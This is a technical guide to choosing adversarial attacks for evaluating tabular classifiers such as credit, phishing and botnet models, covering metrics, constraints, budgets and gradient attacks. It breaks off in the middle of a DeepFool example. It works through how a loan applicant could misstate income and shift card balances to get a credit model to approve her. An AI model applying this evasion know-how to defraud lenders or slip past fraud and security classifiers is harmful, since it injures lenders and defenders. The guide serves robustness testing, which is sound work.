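# Choosing attack families for adversarial robustness evaluation of tabular models

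## What a robustness score for a tabular model measures

A tabular model is a classifier that takes one row of a table, such as a loan application or a network connection, and returns a class for it. Its adversarial robustness is the extent to which it keeps returning the right class when somebody deliberately alters the row. To estimate this, evaluators run an attack program that searches for small changes to test rows that make the model's correct decisions wrong, then report the share of those decisions that stay correct. The score therefore depends on both the program and the model, and it is hard to interpret largely because their effects are difficult to separate.

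Evasion means altering an input to a trained model so that the model decides wrongly. Suppose a loan applicant has an income of $48,000 and card balances at 62% of their limits. The lender's model puts her probability of default at 0.53, and the lender refuses her because it is above 0.50. She would in fact default. She then overstates her income as $49,500 and pays down a card with money borrowed for a week, which lowers her balances to 58% of their limits. The estimate drops to 0.49 and the lender approves the loan, although her ability to repay has not changed. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) built their experiments around this kind of applicant in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. Their attacker may change only income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance and utilisation, the stated purpose of the loan and the postcode.

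Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, give the formal version. For a row x with correct class y and a model h, the attacker wants a change δ such that

h(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfying Ω.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, ε is the perturbation budget (the largest change allowed), and Ω is the list of constraints a possible row must meet, such as fixed features and valid ranges. The distance limit is meant to keep the altered row the same case as the original, but it does this only roughly for tables. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, point out that switching "employed" to "unemployed" changes a single feature, yet a lender would not be wrong to refuse the loan after that change.

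### Counting the rows

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 test rows and the model classifies 900 of them correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged rows that the model gets right:

clean accuracy = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90

The evaluator attacks those 900 rows. The attack changes 400 of them into rows that the model misclassifies, but 40 of the changed rows break a constraint. For example, the total debt may no longer equal the sum of the debts. Simonetto and colleagues count such impossible rows as failures of the attack, which leaves 360 successes.

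attack success rate = 360 / 900 = 0.40

robust accuracy = (900 − 360) / 1,000 = 0.54

Robust accuracy is the share of all test rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so rows it misclassified before the attack count as errors. It equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. For example, if a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test rows correctly and the attack succeeds on 40% of those 900, robust accuracy is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

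Papers use different denominators for robust accuracy. Dyrmishi and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial rows the attack generated, so on their definition the same model under the same attack has a robust accuracy of 0.60. In that case robust accuracy is one minus the attack success rate. A reader can tell which convention a table follows by finding an attack that failed on every row. One network in the tables of Simonetto and colleagues has an accuracy of 95.3% on botnet traffic, both on clean data and under an attack that achieved nothing, so the denominator includes the rows the model misclassified before the attack. If those rows were left out, the accuracy under attack would be 100%.

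Robust accuracy and attack success rate are both valid measures. A model with a clean accuracy of 0.60 cannot have a robust accuracy above 0.60, however stable its decisions are. For this reason, *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of image classifiers, compares models by attack success rate. Attack success rate does not measure how conspicuous the changes were. *TabAttackBench* (2025) adds four measures of that: proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity.

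Credit studies often report ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which concerns ranking and ignores the threshold at which the lender says no. If s is the model's score, x⁺ a random row of the positive class and x⁻ a random row of the other class, then

AUC = P(s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)) + ½ P(s(x⁺) = s(x⁻)).

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. AUC and accuracy can diverge widely under attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues ran PGD, a standard attack that changes a row in many small steps, and allowed it to change every feature. At a budget of 0.4, accuracy was still 0.60 while AUC had fallen to 0.07. An accuracy of 0.60 is not very informative on their data, because about 80% of the loans are repaid and a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right that often. AUC,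 however, does not measure how many applicants crossed the threshold, even though crossing it is all an applicant wants.

All these figures belong to one budget. The Robustness Index averages accuracy under attack over a range of budgets, from zero to a stated maximum. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, write it as

RI = (1 / ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, taken from 0 to ε_max,

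and approximate the integral with the trapezoidal rule on ten budgets between 0 and 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each feature. Say the model above has accuracies of 0.90, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.54 at budgets 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The trapezoids average (0.85 + 0.73 + 0.60) / 3, or about 0.73. So an index of 0.73 and a robust accuracy of 0.54 describe the same model, and the index is the kinder figure because it includes the small budgets at which little happens. Two indices are comparable only if they share the same maximum.

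### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

An evaluator would like to know the share of rows that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and *RobustBlack* notes that for ordinary distance limits it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators instead use attacks, which try some of the permitted changes and return those that make the model misclassify a row.

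An attack may fail to break some rows that another attack could break, so the rows that survive it include all the truly safe ones and possibly others. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. If a better attack broke 200 of the 540 rows that survived in the example, robust accuracy would drop from 0.54 to 0.34 with no change in the model.

A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, calls a successful valid attack a witness, since a single one proves that the weakness exists. It recommends reporting failures together with the search procedure that produced them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that a failed attack cannot guarantee that no adversarial example exists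 within ε, since a stronger attack might find one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" for the same reason, and adds that a success counts against a claim only if it stays within the limits the claim stated. This condition matters for tables because an attack can produce rows the model will never receive, such as a loan application with a negative salary, and these are not evidence against it.

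For some image classifiers there are also proven lower bounds, so the true value lies in a known interval. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports both bounds. Evaluations of tabular models mostly have only the upper bound, which can be very loose. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network called VIME on a botnet dataset. Its accuracy stayed at its clean value of 95.1% under CAPGD, which follows the model's gradients, but fell to 40.8% under MOEVA, which works by trial and selection. For another network, TabNet, accuracy was 96.1% under CAPGD and 0.0% under MOEVA.

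Their results also include a case where the measured robust accuracy must be too high. Under CAA, which runs CAPGD and then MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD failed to break, a network called STG had 38.5% robust accuracy on credit data at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. Any change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the true value at 5 cannot exceed 38.5%. The reported 48.9% is therefore at least ten points too high, because the attack searched the larger space less well.

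The Robustness Index has the same problem because it is an average of upper bounds. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, on phishing data. The index was 0.980 under the ZOO attack, 0.653 under HopSkipJump and 0.362 under Square Attack. Clean accuracy was 0.981. These are single runs, and HopSkipJump was run on 120 test rows while the others were run on 300, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, someone who had run only ZOO would have concluded that the model was almost invulnerable.

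### How attacks find rows, and which rows they may use

An attack family is a group of attacks that find adversarial rows by the same mechanism. Gradient attacks use the derivative of the model's loss, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong, with respect to each feature of the row. The simplest is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size in whichever direction raises the loss:

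x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

For the applicant, the attack computes whether raising or lowering income would push the model towards the wrong answer, does the same for every other feature, and then changes them all at once. PGD repeats this in smaller steps.

Search attacks don't use the model's gradients. They modify rows, query the model and keep the better ones. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss, while MOEVA maintains a population of candidate rows and repeatedly generates new ones from the best. Some search attacks need the model's probabilities, while others need only its decisions. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 distinct attacks in 53 papers on tabular models, of which 19 were gradient-based and 23 gradient-free. Most of the others train a separate model to produce adversarial rows.

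Access to the model is a poor basis for grouping attacks into families. ZOO only queries the model, as a search attack does, but it uses the outputs to estimate the derivative and then follows that estimate. Where the model's output is flat, the estimate is zero and gives ZOO no direction to move in, as happened with XGBoost above.

Undirected noise changes rows at random, with no feedback from the model. In the salt-and-pepper noise used by Niewzwaag and colleagues, a set proportion of feature values jumps to its minimum or maximum. They also used FGSM and PGD to try to get bad loans approved, and these attacks reduced the number of defaults predicted by logistic regression from about 17,230 to 15,950. Salt-and-pepper noise raised that number, which doesn't help an applicant. Noise is worth running as a control, but it makes sense to keep it separate from attacks, and Dyrmishi and colleagues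 leave purely random perturbations out of their review of attacks.

The word "stochastic" can describe both Square Attack and salt-and-pepper noise, but they test a model differently. Square Attack generates random proposals and checks each against the model, so its successes accumulate over hundreds of queries, while salt-and-pepper noise is drawn only once. A report that lists "a stochastic attack" should specify which of these was used, because surviving noise is a far weaker result than surviving a randomised search.

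Constraint handling, the way an attack keeps changed rows possible, is a separate axis. It determines which rows are allowed and has no bearing on how the attack finds them, so either mechanism can come with strict constraints or with none. The survey of attacks in Simonetto and colleagues shows the two varying independently, and the noise of Niewzwaag and colleagues fits the same grid:

| Attack | How it finds rows | Constraints it supports |
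|---|---|---|
| LowProFool | gradient | none |
| CPGD, CAPGD | gradient | categories, discrete values, relations between features |
| BF* | search | categories, discrete values |
| MOEVA | search | categories, discrete values, relations between features |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | no feedback | fixed features, categories |

If LowProFool does worse than MOEVA on a model, the cause could be its reliance on gradients or its lack of feature constraints, and the comparison alone cannot separate these causes. AURORA, the evaluation tool in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), addresses this by requiring all its attacks to respect the same feature constraints.

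### The models and the recurring datasets

Three kinds of model appear in these studies. Neural networks have usable derivatives, so gradient attacks apply to them directly; the five designs that recur are TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. A random forest averages the trees' outputs, while XGBoost sums them, with each tree correcting the errors of earlier ones. The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The third and newer kind is the tabular foundation model. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. Both are pretrained on synthetic tables and classify new rows by using labelled examples at prediction time, with no further training.

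The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks rows of the training data and trains the model on the altered rows with their correct labels. Niewzwaag and colleagues, for instance, mixed 20% attacked rows with 80% clean ones.

Four datasets come up repeatedly. The figures come from *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a public benchmark of tabular robustness.

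| Dataset | Critical class | Rows | Features | Constraints | Share of critical class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| LCLD | "rejected" loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
| CTU | botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| WiDS | intensive-care patients who died | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |

The label "rejected" in LCLD is misleading, because every row is a loan that Lending Club, an American lending platform, approved. The critical class consists of loans that borrowers failed to repay. Niewzwaag and colleagues also use Lending Club data, but a different extract of about 396,000 loans, so their figures are not interchangeable with the LCLD figures.

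The critical class is the one an attacker wants to escape, and the studies that use these four datasets attack only rows of that class. Djilani and colleagues note that robust accuracy then equals recall under attack, which for phishing is the share of phishing pages the model still catches. The published clean accuracies on CTU, around 95%, also cover only botnet rows. A model that never flagged botnet traffic would score zero on those rows, even though it would be right on 99.3% of all rows. Robust accuracy also does not count false alarms. A model that flagged every row as botnet traffic would have a robust accuracy of 100% and be useless, so robust accuracy needs to be read alongside precision, which Simonetto and colleagues report in the appendix to TabularBench.

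## Setting what the attacker may change and keeping rows valid

A robust accuracy holds only for the attacker the evaluator assumed, so it makes sense to define that attacker before choosing any attack. Six decisions cover most of the definition. The right-hand column shows them for the loan applicant who overstated her income.

| Decision | Options | Loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | any wrong class, or one chosen class | from "default" to "repay" |
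| Access | gradients, probabilities or labels only | labels only: approved or refused |
| Changeable features | a list, with directions if needed | income, card balances, loan amount |
| Distance measure | largest change, total change, number of changes | largest change, as a share of the feature's range |
| Perturbation budget | a number ε | 0.05 |
| Query budget | model calls per row | three applications |

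With two classes, "any wrong class" and "one chosen class" are the same goal. With more classes, the goals differ, and so do the rows that can be used to test them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* sampled 1,000 rows for its network traffic test, but the attacks that aimed for class 0 (harmless traffic) could use only 737 because the other 263 already belonged to that class.

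The attacker's access needs to be described more precisely than by the usual labels "white-box" (the attacker has the model's internals) and "black-box" (the attacker sees only outputs). *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sets out ten scenarios, ranging from an attacker who has the model, its training data and the rules that link the features, to an attacker who has none of these. In the paper's query scenario, the attacker collects only the model's binary output. But the paper tests this scenario with MOEVA, a search attack that uses the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over to, for example, a loan applicant who learns only whether she was approved.

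The scenarios also differ in whether the attacker knows the rules linking the features. Transfer attacks, which the attacker computes on one model and replays against another, never succeeded without that knowledge, partly because the scoring counts rows that break a rule as failures. An evaluator testing the worst case should assume that the attacker knows the rules.

The query budget alone can determine the result. MOEVA usually runs for 100 generations of 100 new rows each, or 10,000 model calls per attacked row. Simonetto and colleagues found that the VIME network's robust accuracy on botnet traffic was 88.8% at 2,500 calls, 40.8% at 10,000 and 1.3% at 40,000.

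### What epsilon means

The perturbation budget ε is a bare number, and its meaning depends on the units of the features. Suppose the loan amounts in a dataset run from $1,000 to $41,000, with a standard deviation of $8,000. An attack with ε = 0.1 on each feature could then change the amount by very different sums:

| Scaling of the loan amount | Largest change at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| none | $0.10 |
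| divided by the standard deviation | $800 |
| divided by the range | $4,000 |

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) divides by the range and sets ε to 1/30, which would allow a change of about $1,333 here. Range scaling is sensitive to outliers. If one applicant reported an income of $9 million and the lowest income was zero, 1/30 of the range would be $300,000, and the attack could give almost any applicant a high income.

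The distance measure matters as much. Three are common, for a change δ with components δᵢ:

L∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

L2 = √(Σ δᵢ²)

L0 = the number of features with δᵢ ≠ 0

LCLD, the Lending Club credit dataset, has 28 features. If the attacker could change all of them and each were scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 would allow moving one feature by 0.5 or all 28 by about 0.094 each. An L∞ budget of 0.5 would allow moving all 28 by 0.5 each.

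In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) suggest L∞ for continuous features, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) for binary features and L2 for a mixture. Simonetto and colleagues use L2 with ε = 0.5 in their 2024 study, saying that L2 suits both numbers and categories. However, this budget may be too small for the attack to change a category. A network usually receives a category as a one-hot encoding, with one column per possible value, set to 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the rest. Switching the purpose of a loan from "car" to "medical" changes two columns by 1 each, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. That exceeds the budget of 0.5, so the attack can't make the switch unless it scales the category columns differently.

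By contrast, CaFA's range-scaled distance covers only ordered features, so switching a category doesn't increase it. To make up for this, Ben-Tov and colleagues also reduce the number of changed features. They run the attack, freeze the feature whose change seems to have contributed least, and run it again, until it stops improving or reaches a limit on rounds.

An evaluator can also avoid choosing ε. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines the attack as a search for the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier while satisfying every constraint. This gives a distance for each row instead of a yes or no at one budget, but the distance depends on scaling just as ε does.

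### Four kinds of constraint

A small change can still produce an impossible row. In their 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules a row must satisfy to be possible into four types, and the first three are easy to enforce.

| Constraint | Example | Usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | date of birth | leave the feature out of every update |
| Range | age lies between 0 and 120 | clip the value to the nearest limit |
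| Data type | the number of accounts is whole; a loan has one purpose | round; keep one category |
| Relation between features | open accounts ≤ total accounts | one of the methods below |

Even simple constraints involve choices. For LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues set each feature's range to the extreme values in the training data, so a genuine applicant with a slightly higher income than anyone in the training set would count as impossible. They also did not let the attacker change the 19 features that Lending Club controls. Some features can change in only one direction. In the CTU botnet data, an attacker may add network connections but cannot remove any.

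Relations cause most of the difficulty. The monthly instalment I on a loan depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months T:

I = L · r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.4308 and the instalment is

I = 10,000 × 0.014308 / 0.4308 ≈ 332.14.

If the attack cuts the amount to 9,500 and leaves the rate and term unchanged, the instalment must fall to about 315.54. A row with an amount of 9,500 and an instalment of 332.14 is invalid because no loan with that rate and term has both values.

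In the same example, the formula gives 332.1431 but a lender's table holds 332.14, so a check for exact equality would reject the original row. It is sensible to allow a small tolerance and to run all the constraints on the unchanged test rows before any attack, because a constraint that genuine rows break is wrong, or at least too strict.

### Ways to enforce relations

The method that takes the least extra work is to attack without constraints and discard the invalid rows afterwards, but often no rows remain. Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD this way on neural networks for credit and botnet data, alongside attacks that handle constraints. They report separately on rows that satisfy the constraints within the budget, rows that fool the model, and rows that do both.

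| Data | Attack | Valid | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 0.00% | 22.20% | 0.00% |
| LCLD | PGD, then a solver | 2.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LCLD | C-PGD (penalty) | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| LCLD | MOEVA (search) | 100.00% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| CTU | PGD | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| CTU | PGD, then a solver | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CTU | C-PGD (penalty) | 0.00% | 17.57% | 0.00% |
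| CTU | MOEVA (search) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

PGD fooled the botnet network on every row without producing a single valid one.

**Penalties.** C-PGD, the authors' constrained version of PGD, adds the constraints to the quantity that the attack maximises:

loss(x + δ) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ω), summed over the constraints ω.

Each penalty is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the violation. For a ≤ b it is max(0, a − b), so a row with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 2. For a = b it is |a − b|. If two constraints must both hold, the combined penalty is the sum of their penalties, and if either is enough, it is the smaller of the two.

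For the loan with its rate and term fixed, the penalty is |I − 0.0332 L|, which comes to 16.60 once the attack has cut the amount but not the instalment. Following the penalty's derivatives lowers the instalment, as the attacker needs, but also pushes the amount back up, which undoes the attack. With one constraint, these two effects may balance. CTU has 360 relations, and Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure there to penalty derivatives that point in different or even opposite directions. The method takes little compute because it needs only derivatives, but it does not guarantee a valid row.

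After each step of the attack, a repair step recalculates every feature that a constraint sets equal to an expression, such as the instalment formula. For example, if the attack cuts the loan amount to 9,500, the repair sets the instalment to 315.54, so the next attack step starts from a possible loan.

Simonetto and colleagues measured how much repairing rows at each step helps CAPGD, their improved gradient attack, by switching the repair off. On LCLD, robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4% for TabNet and from 2.6% to 17.9% for VIME, so testing without repair would have made both networks look much more robust than they were. On the phishing and intensive-care data, the repair made almost no difference.

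Repair cannot handle inequalities or equations with several features on the left-hand side, which Simonetto and colleagues list as an open problem. It can also use up the perturbation budget. Suppose instalments have a range of $1,300. The $500 cut in the amount changes that feature by 0.0125 of its range, and repair changes the instalment by 0.0128 of its range, so the L2 distance becomes about 0.018. CAPGD repairs the row after pulling it back within ε, so the repair can push it out again, and the final check then rejects it.

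The timing of the repair also matters. The constrained attacks in AURORA, the evaluation tool from *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, repair each row once, after the search ends, by rounding whole-number features and keeping only the largest value in each one-hot group. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions of a CatBoost model (a tree ensemble) without constraints and 42.9% with this final repair. A late repair changes the row after the attack has stopped querying the model, so some successful attacks no longer change the prediction.

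**Linked updates.** FENCE, an attack by Chernikova and Oprea, always changes features that depend on each other together, as a family. According to Simonetto and colleagues, it repeatedly finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes that feature's whole family, and adjusts any change that breaks a constraint until the row is feasible again. In network traffic, a family might hold the number of packets, the bytes and the duration for one port. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) ranks FENCE among the attacks that handle the widest set of constraints. However, someone has to define the families and their update rules by hand, and Simonetto and colleagues report that the public code is too closely tied to botnet data to be reused elsewhere.

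A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. After PGD has changed a row to fool the model, a solver can move the row to a nearby valid one, but this second change can undo the attack. On CTU, every row produced this way was valid, and the model classified all of them correctly, because the solver enforces the constraints without using the model.

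CaFA uses a solver with more success. It also removes the need to write the relations by hand:

1. A database tool searches the training data for denial constraints, which are combinations of comparisons that must not all hold at once. A web page in which 100% of the links are empty, for instance, cannot also have 20% external links. The tool tolerates violations of up to 1%, because otherwise one damaged row could eliminate a true rule.
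2. CaFA ranks the rules and keeps the best. Checking a rule means comparing the attacked row with training rows, so keeping everything would require as many checks as there are rules times training rows.
3. A version of PGD for tables changes the row while respecting ranges and data types.
4. If the row breaks a rule, the solver may alter some features, at most half of them, and a binary search looks for the smallest number that works. The fewer features it alters, the better the chance that the row still fools the model.

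Mined rules can be wrong in two ways, and Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both. Completeness is the share of genuine rows that the rules accept. Soundness is the share of deliberately broken rows that they reject. If 930 of 1,000 genuine rows pass, completeness is 0.93. If the evaluator then breaks a known true rule in each of those 930 and the mined rules reject 700, soundness is about 0.75. Low completeness makes a model look too robust, because the attack can't use some rows that a real person could submit, while low soundness makes it look too weak.

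Before CaFA, Sheatsley and colleagues found that few attacked rows satisfied mined constraints, and concluded that such constraints make models more robust. CaFA's gradient attack reached a success rate of 87.6% under the same type of constraints, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from a weak attack. But CaFA's three datasets have only 10 to 13 features each, so it is unclear whether its projection would work on CTU, which has 756.

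*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA for its tests on tabular data and describes it as ensuring valid inputs. CaFA ensures only that rows satisfy the mined rules, so rows can still be invalid if those rules are wrong or incomplete.

### Scoring rows that break a constraint

Any attack method will produce some invalid rows, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Simonetto and colleagues count them as failed attacks in their Constrained Adaptive Attack study. This suits the deployment they describe, where a monitor quarantines and rejects any input that breaks a constraint. A lender that never checks the instalment against the loan amount has no such monitor, so the same rule would count a working attack as a failure.

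AURORA instead reduces the weight of attacks whose rows lie far from the originals. It measures a distance D between clean and attacked rows, adding the scaled change in numerical features to the number of changed category columns, and compares it with a threshold:

Threshold = 2C + Σ |median(Xⱼ)|

C is the number of categorical features, each of which contributes 2 because a switch changes two columns. The sum runs over the numerical features. Write t for the threshold and x for the amount by which D exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. The weight is then

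- 1, if x = 0
- 1 − 0.9x / t, if 0 < x ≤ t
- t / (20(x − t/2)), if x > t.

For the unconstrained HopSkipJump attack, D was 147.22 and the threshold was 4.03. This gives a weight of about 0.0014, which reduces the misclassification rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The published median distance reproduces the published result, so AURORA appears to apply one weight to the whole attack rather than weighting each row. An attack could then keep its full weight even if a large minority of its rows were absurd.

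The threshold depends on feature scaling. An example is a credit table with two categorical features and one numerical feature, the loan amount from before, which has a median of $12,000 and a mean of $14,000. The last column shows how much the loan amount would have to change to reach the threshold if no category changed.

| Scaling of the amount | Scaled median | Threshold | Change that reaches it |
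|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12,000 | 12,004 | $12,004 |
| range, from 0 to 1 | 0.275 | 4.275 | $171,000 |
| mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −0.25 | 4.25 | $34,000 |
| median 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 4 | $32,000 |

With range scaling, the amount can never reach the threshold because its whole range is $40,000. This happens because the threshold uses medians, which describe where values lie, while a limit on changes should depend on how widely values spread. In AURORA's experiment, the two categorical features contributed 4 to the threshold and the numerical medians only 0.02 to 0.07. In a table with no categorical features and medians of zero, the threshold would be zero, and any change would reduce the attack's weight to zero.

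As the paper words it, AURORA's extra penalty for invalid rows also misses some of them, because it applies only when the distance already exceeds the threshold. A row with two active values in one category is impossible, but it differs from the original in a single column, so its distance stays below the 4.03 threshold and it keeps its full weight. The adjusted rate of 10.2% for a constrained Boundary Attack looks like a misprint, because it is above the raw rate of 9.4% and a weight of at most 1 cannot raise a rate. The paper's count of changed predictions confirms the 9.4%.

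Invalid rows also reach AURORA's overall score, which is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the adjusted success rate, the adjusted misclassification rate and the relative loss of accuracy. The third has no adjustment. For the unconstrained attacks in the worst case this gives

100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07) / 3 ≈ 73.

Nearly all of the 27 lost points come from rows whose other two terms the adjustment had reduced to almost nothing. Counting invalid rows as failures is cruder but easier to interpret, provided the evaluator also reports how many rows fooled the model before the validity check, as in the table for PGD and MOEVA above. The evaluator can report distance in a separate column.

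### Budgets in money

The distance between the original and altered rows is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Raising a stated income by 3% may take a few keystrokes or a forged payslip, depending on what the lender checks, while lowering a card balance by 3% takes cash. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes that evaluators consider what each change costs the attacker and what the attacker gains from it.

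A simple version replaces ε with a sum of money B:

Σ cᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ B

Suppose a forged payslip costs $200 in total and borrowing money for a week to pay down a card costs $15 per percentage point of utilisation. Lowering her utilisation from 62% to 58% costs the applicant $60, or $260 if she also needs the payslip. Both plans are profitable if the loan is worth $1,000 to her, but only the first is if it is worth $150. Costs can also depend on the direction of a change, since running up a card balance is easier than paying it down. An ordinary distance can't represent this because it is the same in both directions.

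The drawback is that somebody has to set a cost for changing each feature. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that the method therefore doesn't transfer between domains, and they use range-scaled distance and the number of changed features as automatic substitutes. These substitutes are reasonable for comparing models across datasets. But a lender testing its own model probably knows enough about fraud to set rough costs, and could repeat the evaluation with the costs halved and doubled.

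### From a valid row to a real object

A row summarizes a real object, such as a web page, a program or a person's finances. Correct constraints allow the row of every real object, but they may also allow rows that match no object the attacker can make. Finding an object that produces a given row is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

The phishing dataset has 14 relations, including rules such as "the hostname is no longer than the whole address". Some of its features come from outside services, including Google's index and PageRank, a measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. An attack that raises a phishing page's PageRank can satisfy all 14 relations even though the phisher has no way to make that change. The evaluator can prevent this by making such features immutable, but can't identify them by checking the relations alone.

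An attacker can instead change the object itself and recompute its features. This guarantees feasible rows only if the changes keep the object working, so researchers who evolved malicious PDF files and Windows programs had to run each candidate through a checker. Such attacks are slow, and each works in only one domain. Simonetto and colleagues cite earlier work on text, malware and botnets as evidence that constrained attacks on rows can be an effective substitute and need only a fraction of the computation. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried turning rows into phishing pages, and had more success with CaFA's rows than with rows from earlier attacks.

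In credit scoring, a lender typically computes some features itself, using formulas the applicant never sees. If she changes her stated income, her debt-to-income ratio also changes, as does any internal feature built on either. An attack that edits the final row directly lets her set columns that she can only change indirectly. Where the lender's feature code is available, the evaluator should therefore apply her changes to the application form and run that code on the result.

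## Choosing a gradient attack

Gradient attacks differ mainly in what they use the gradient for. FGSM and PGD try to maximize the model's loss within a fixed perturbation budget. DeepFool and LowProFool look for the smallest change to a row that changes the model's predicted class. CPGD and CAPGD are versions of PGD for tables with constraints.

### Raising the loss within a budget

Suppose the lender scores the loan applicant with a logistic regression on two features: income as a share of $100,000, and card utilisation. The probability of default p comes from a score z:

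z = 0.49 − 4 · income + 2.5 · utilisation

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Her income of $48,000 counts as 0.48 and her utilisation is 0.62, so z = 0.12 and p = 0.53. Since she would in fact default, the loss is −log p, and its derivative is

∇L = (p − 1) · (−4, 2.5) = −0.47 · (−4, 2.5) ≈ (1.88, −1.18).

The loss grows if income rises or utilisation falls. FGSM keeps only these two signs. With ε = 0.05 it moves the row to

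x′ = (0.48 + 0.05, 0.62 − 0.05) = (0.53, 0.57),

where z = −0.205 and p = 0.45, so the lender approves the loan.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived this step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by treating the loss as linear near the original row. If the only limit is on the largest change to any feature, the best move on a linear function is to push every feature to that limit. For logistic regression the result is exact, so no other change within 0.05 gets the applicant's p below 0.45. Her score can move by at most ε · Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the model's weights. Here that is 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.325, and the sum grows with the number of features even though ε stays the same. Random noise has no such effect, because its changes to the score cancel out on average. Of the four ways to move both of her features by 0.05, only one gets the loan approved.

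In a neural network the loss curves, and the derivative at the original row may be misleading a short distance away. FGSM ignores this because its purpose is speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the derivative after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any row outside the budget to the nearest row inside it. With α = 0.03, two steps would take the applicant's income from 0.48 to 0.51 and then 0.54, and the projection would bring it back to 0.53. Under an L2 budget, PGD follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer.

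On the logistic regression, PGD produces the same final row as FGSM. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared the two attacks on five datasets and found similar values on every measure of how noticeable the changes were. For logistic regression on the Adult data, both attacks scored 0.0787 on one of those measures.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final losses were nearly the same each time. They conjectured that no attack using only first derivatives would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. However, their images did not have to satisfy any relations between features. On tabular data, one constrained version of PGD can miss almost every adversarial row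 that another version finds, as the results for CPGD and CAPGD below show.

### Looking for the smallest change

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, asks how far a row is from the boundary. Let f be a score that is zero on the boundary, such as z above. If f is linear with weights w, the shortest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

For the applicant this gives

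r = −0.12 / 22.25 · (−4, 2.5) ≈ (0.0216, −0.0135),

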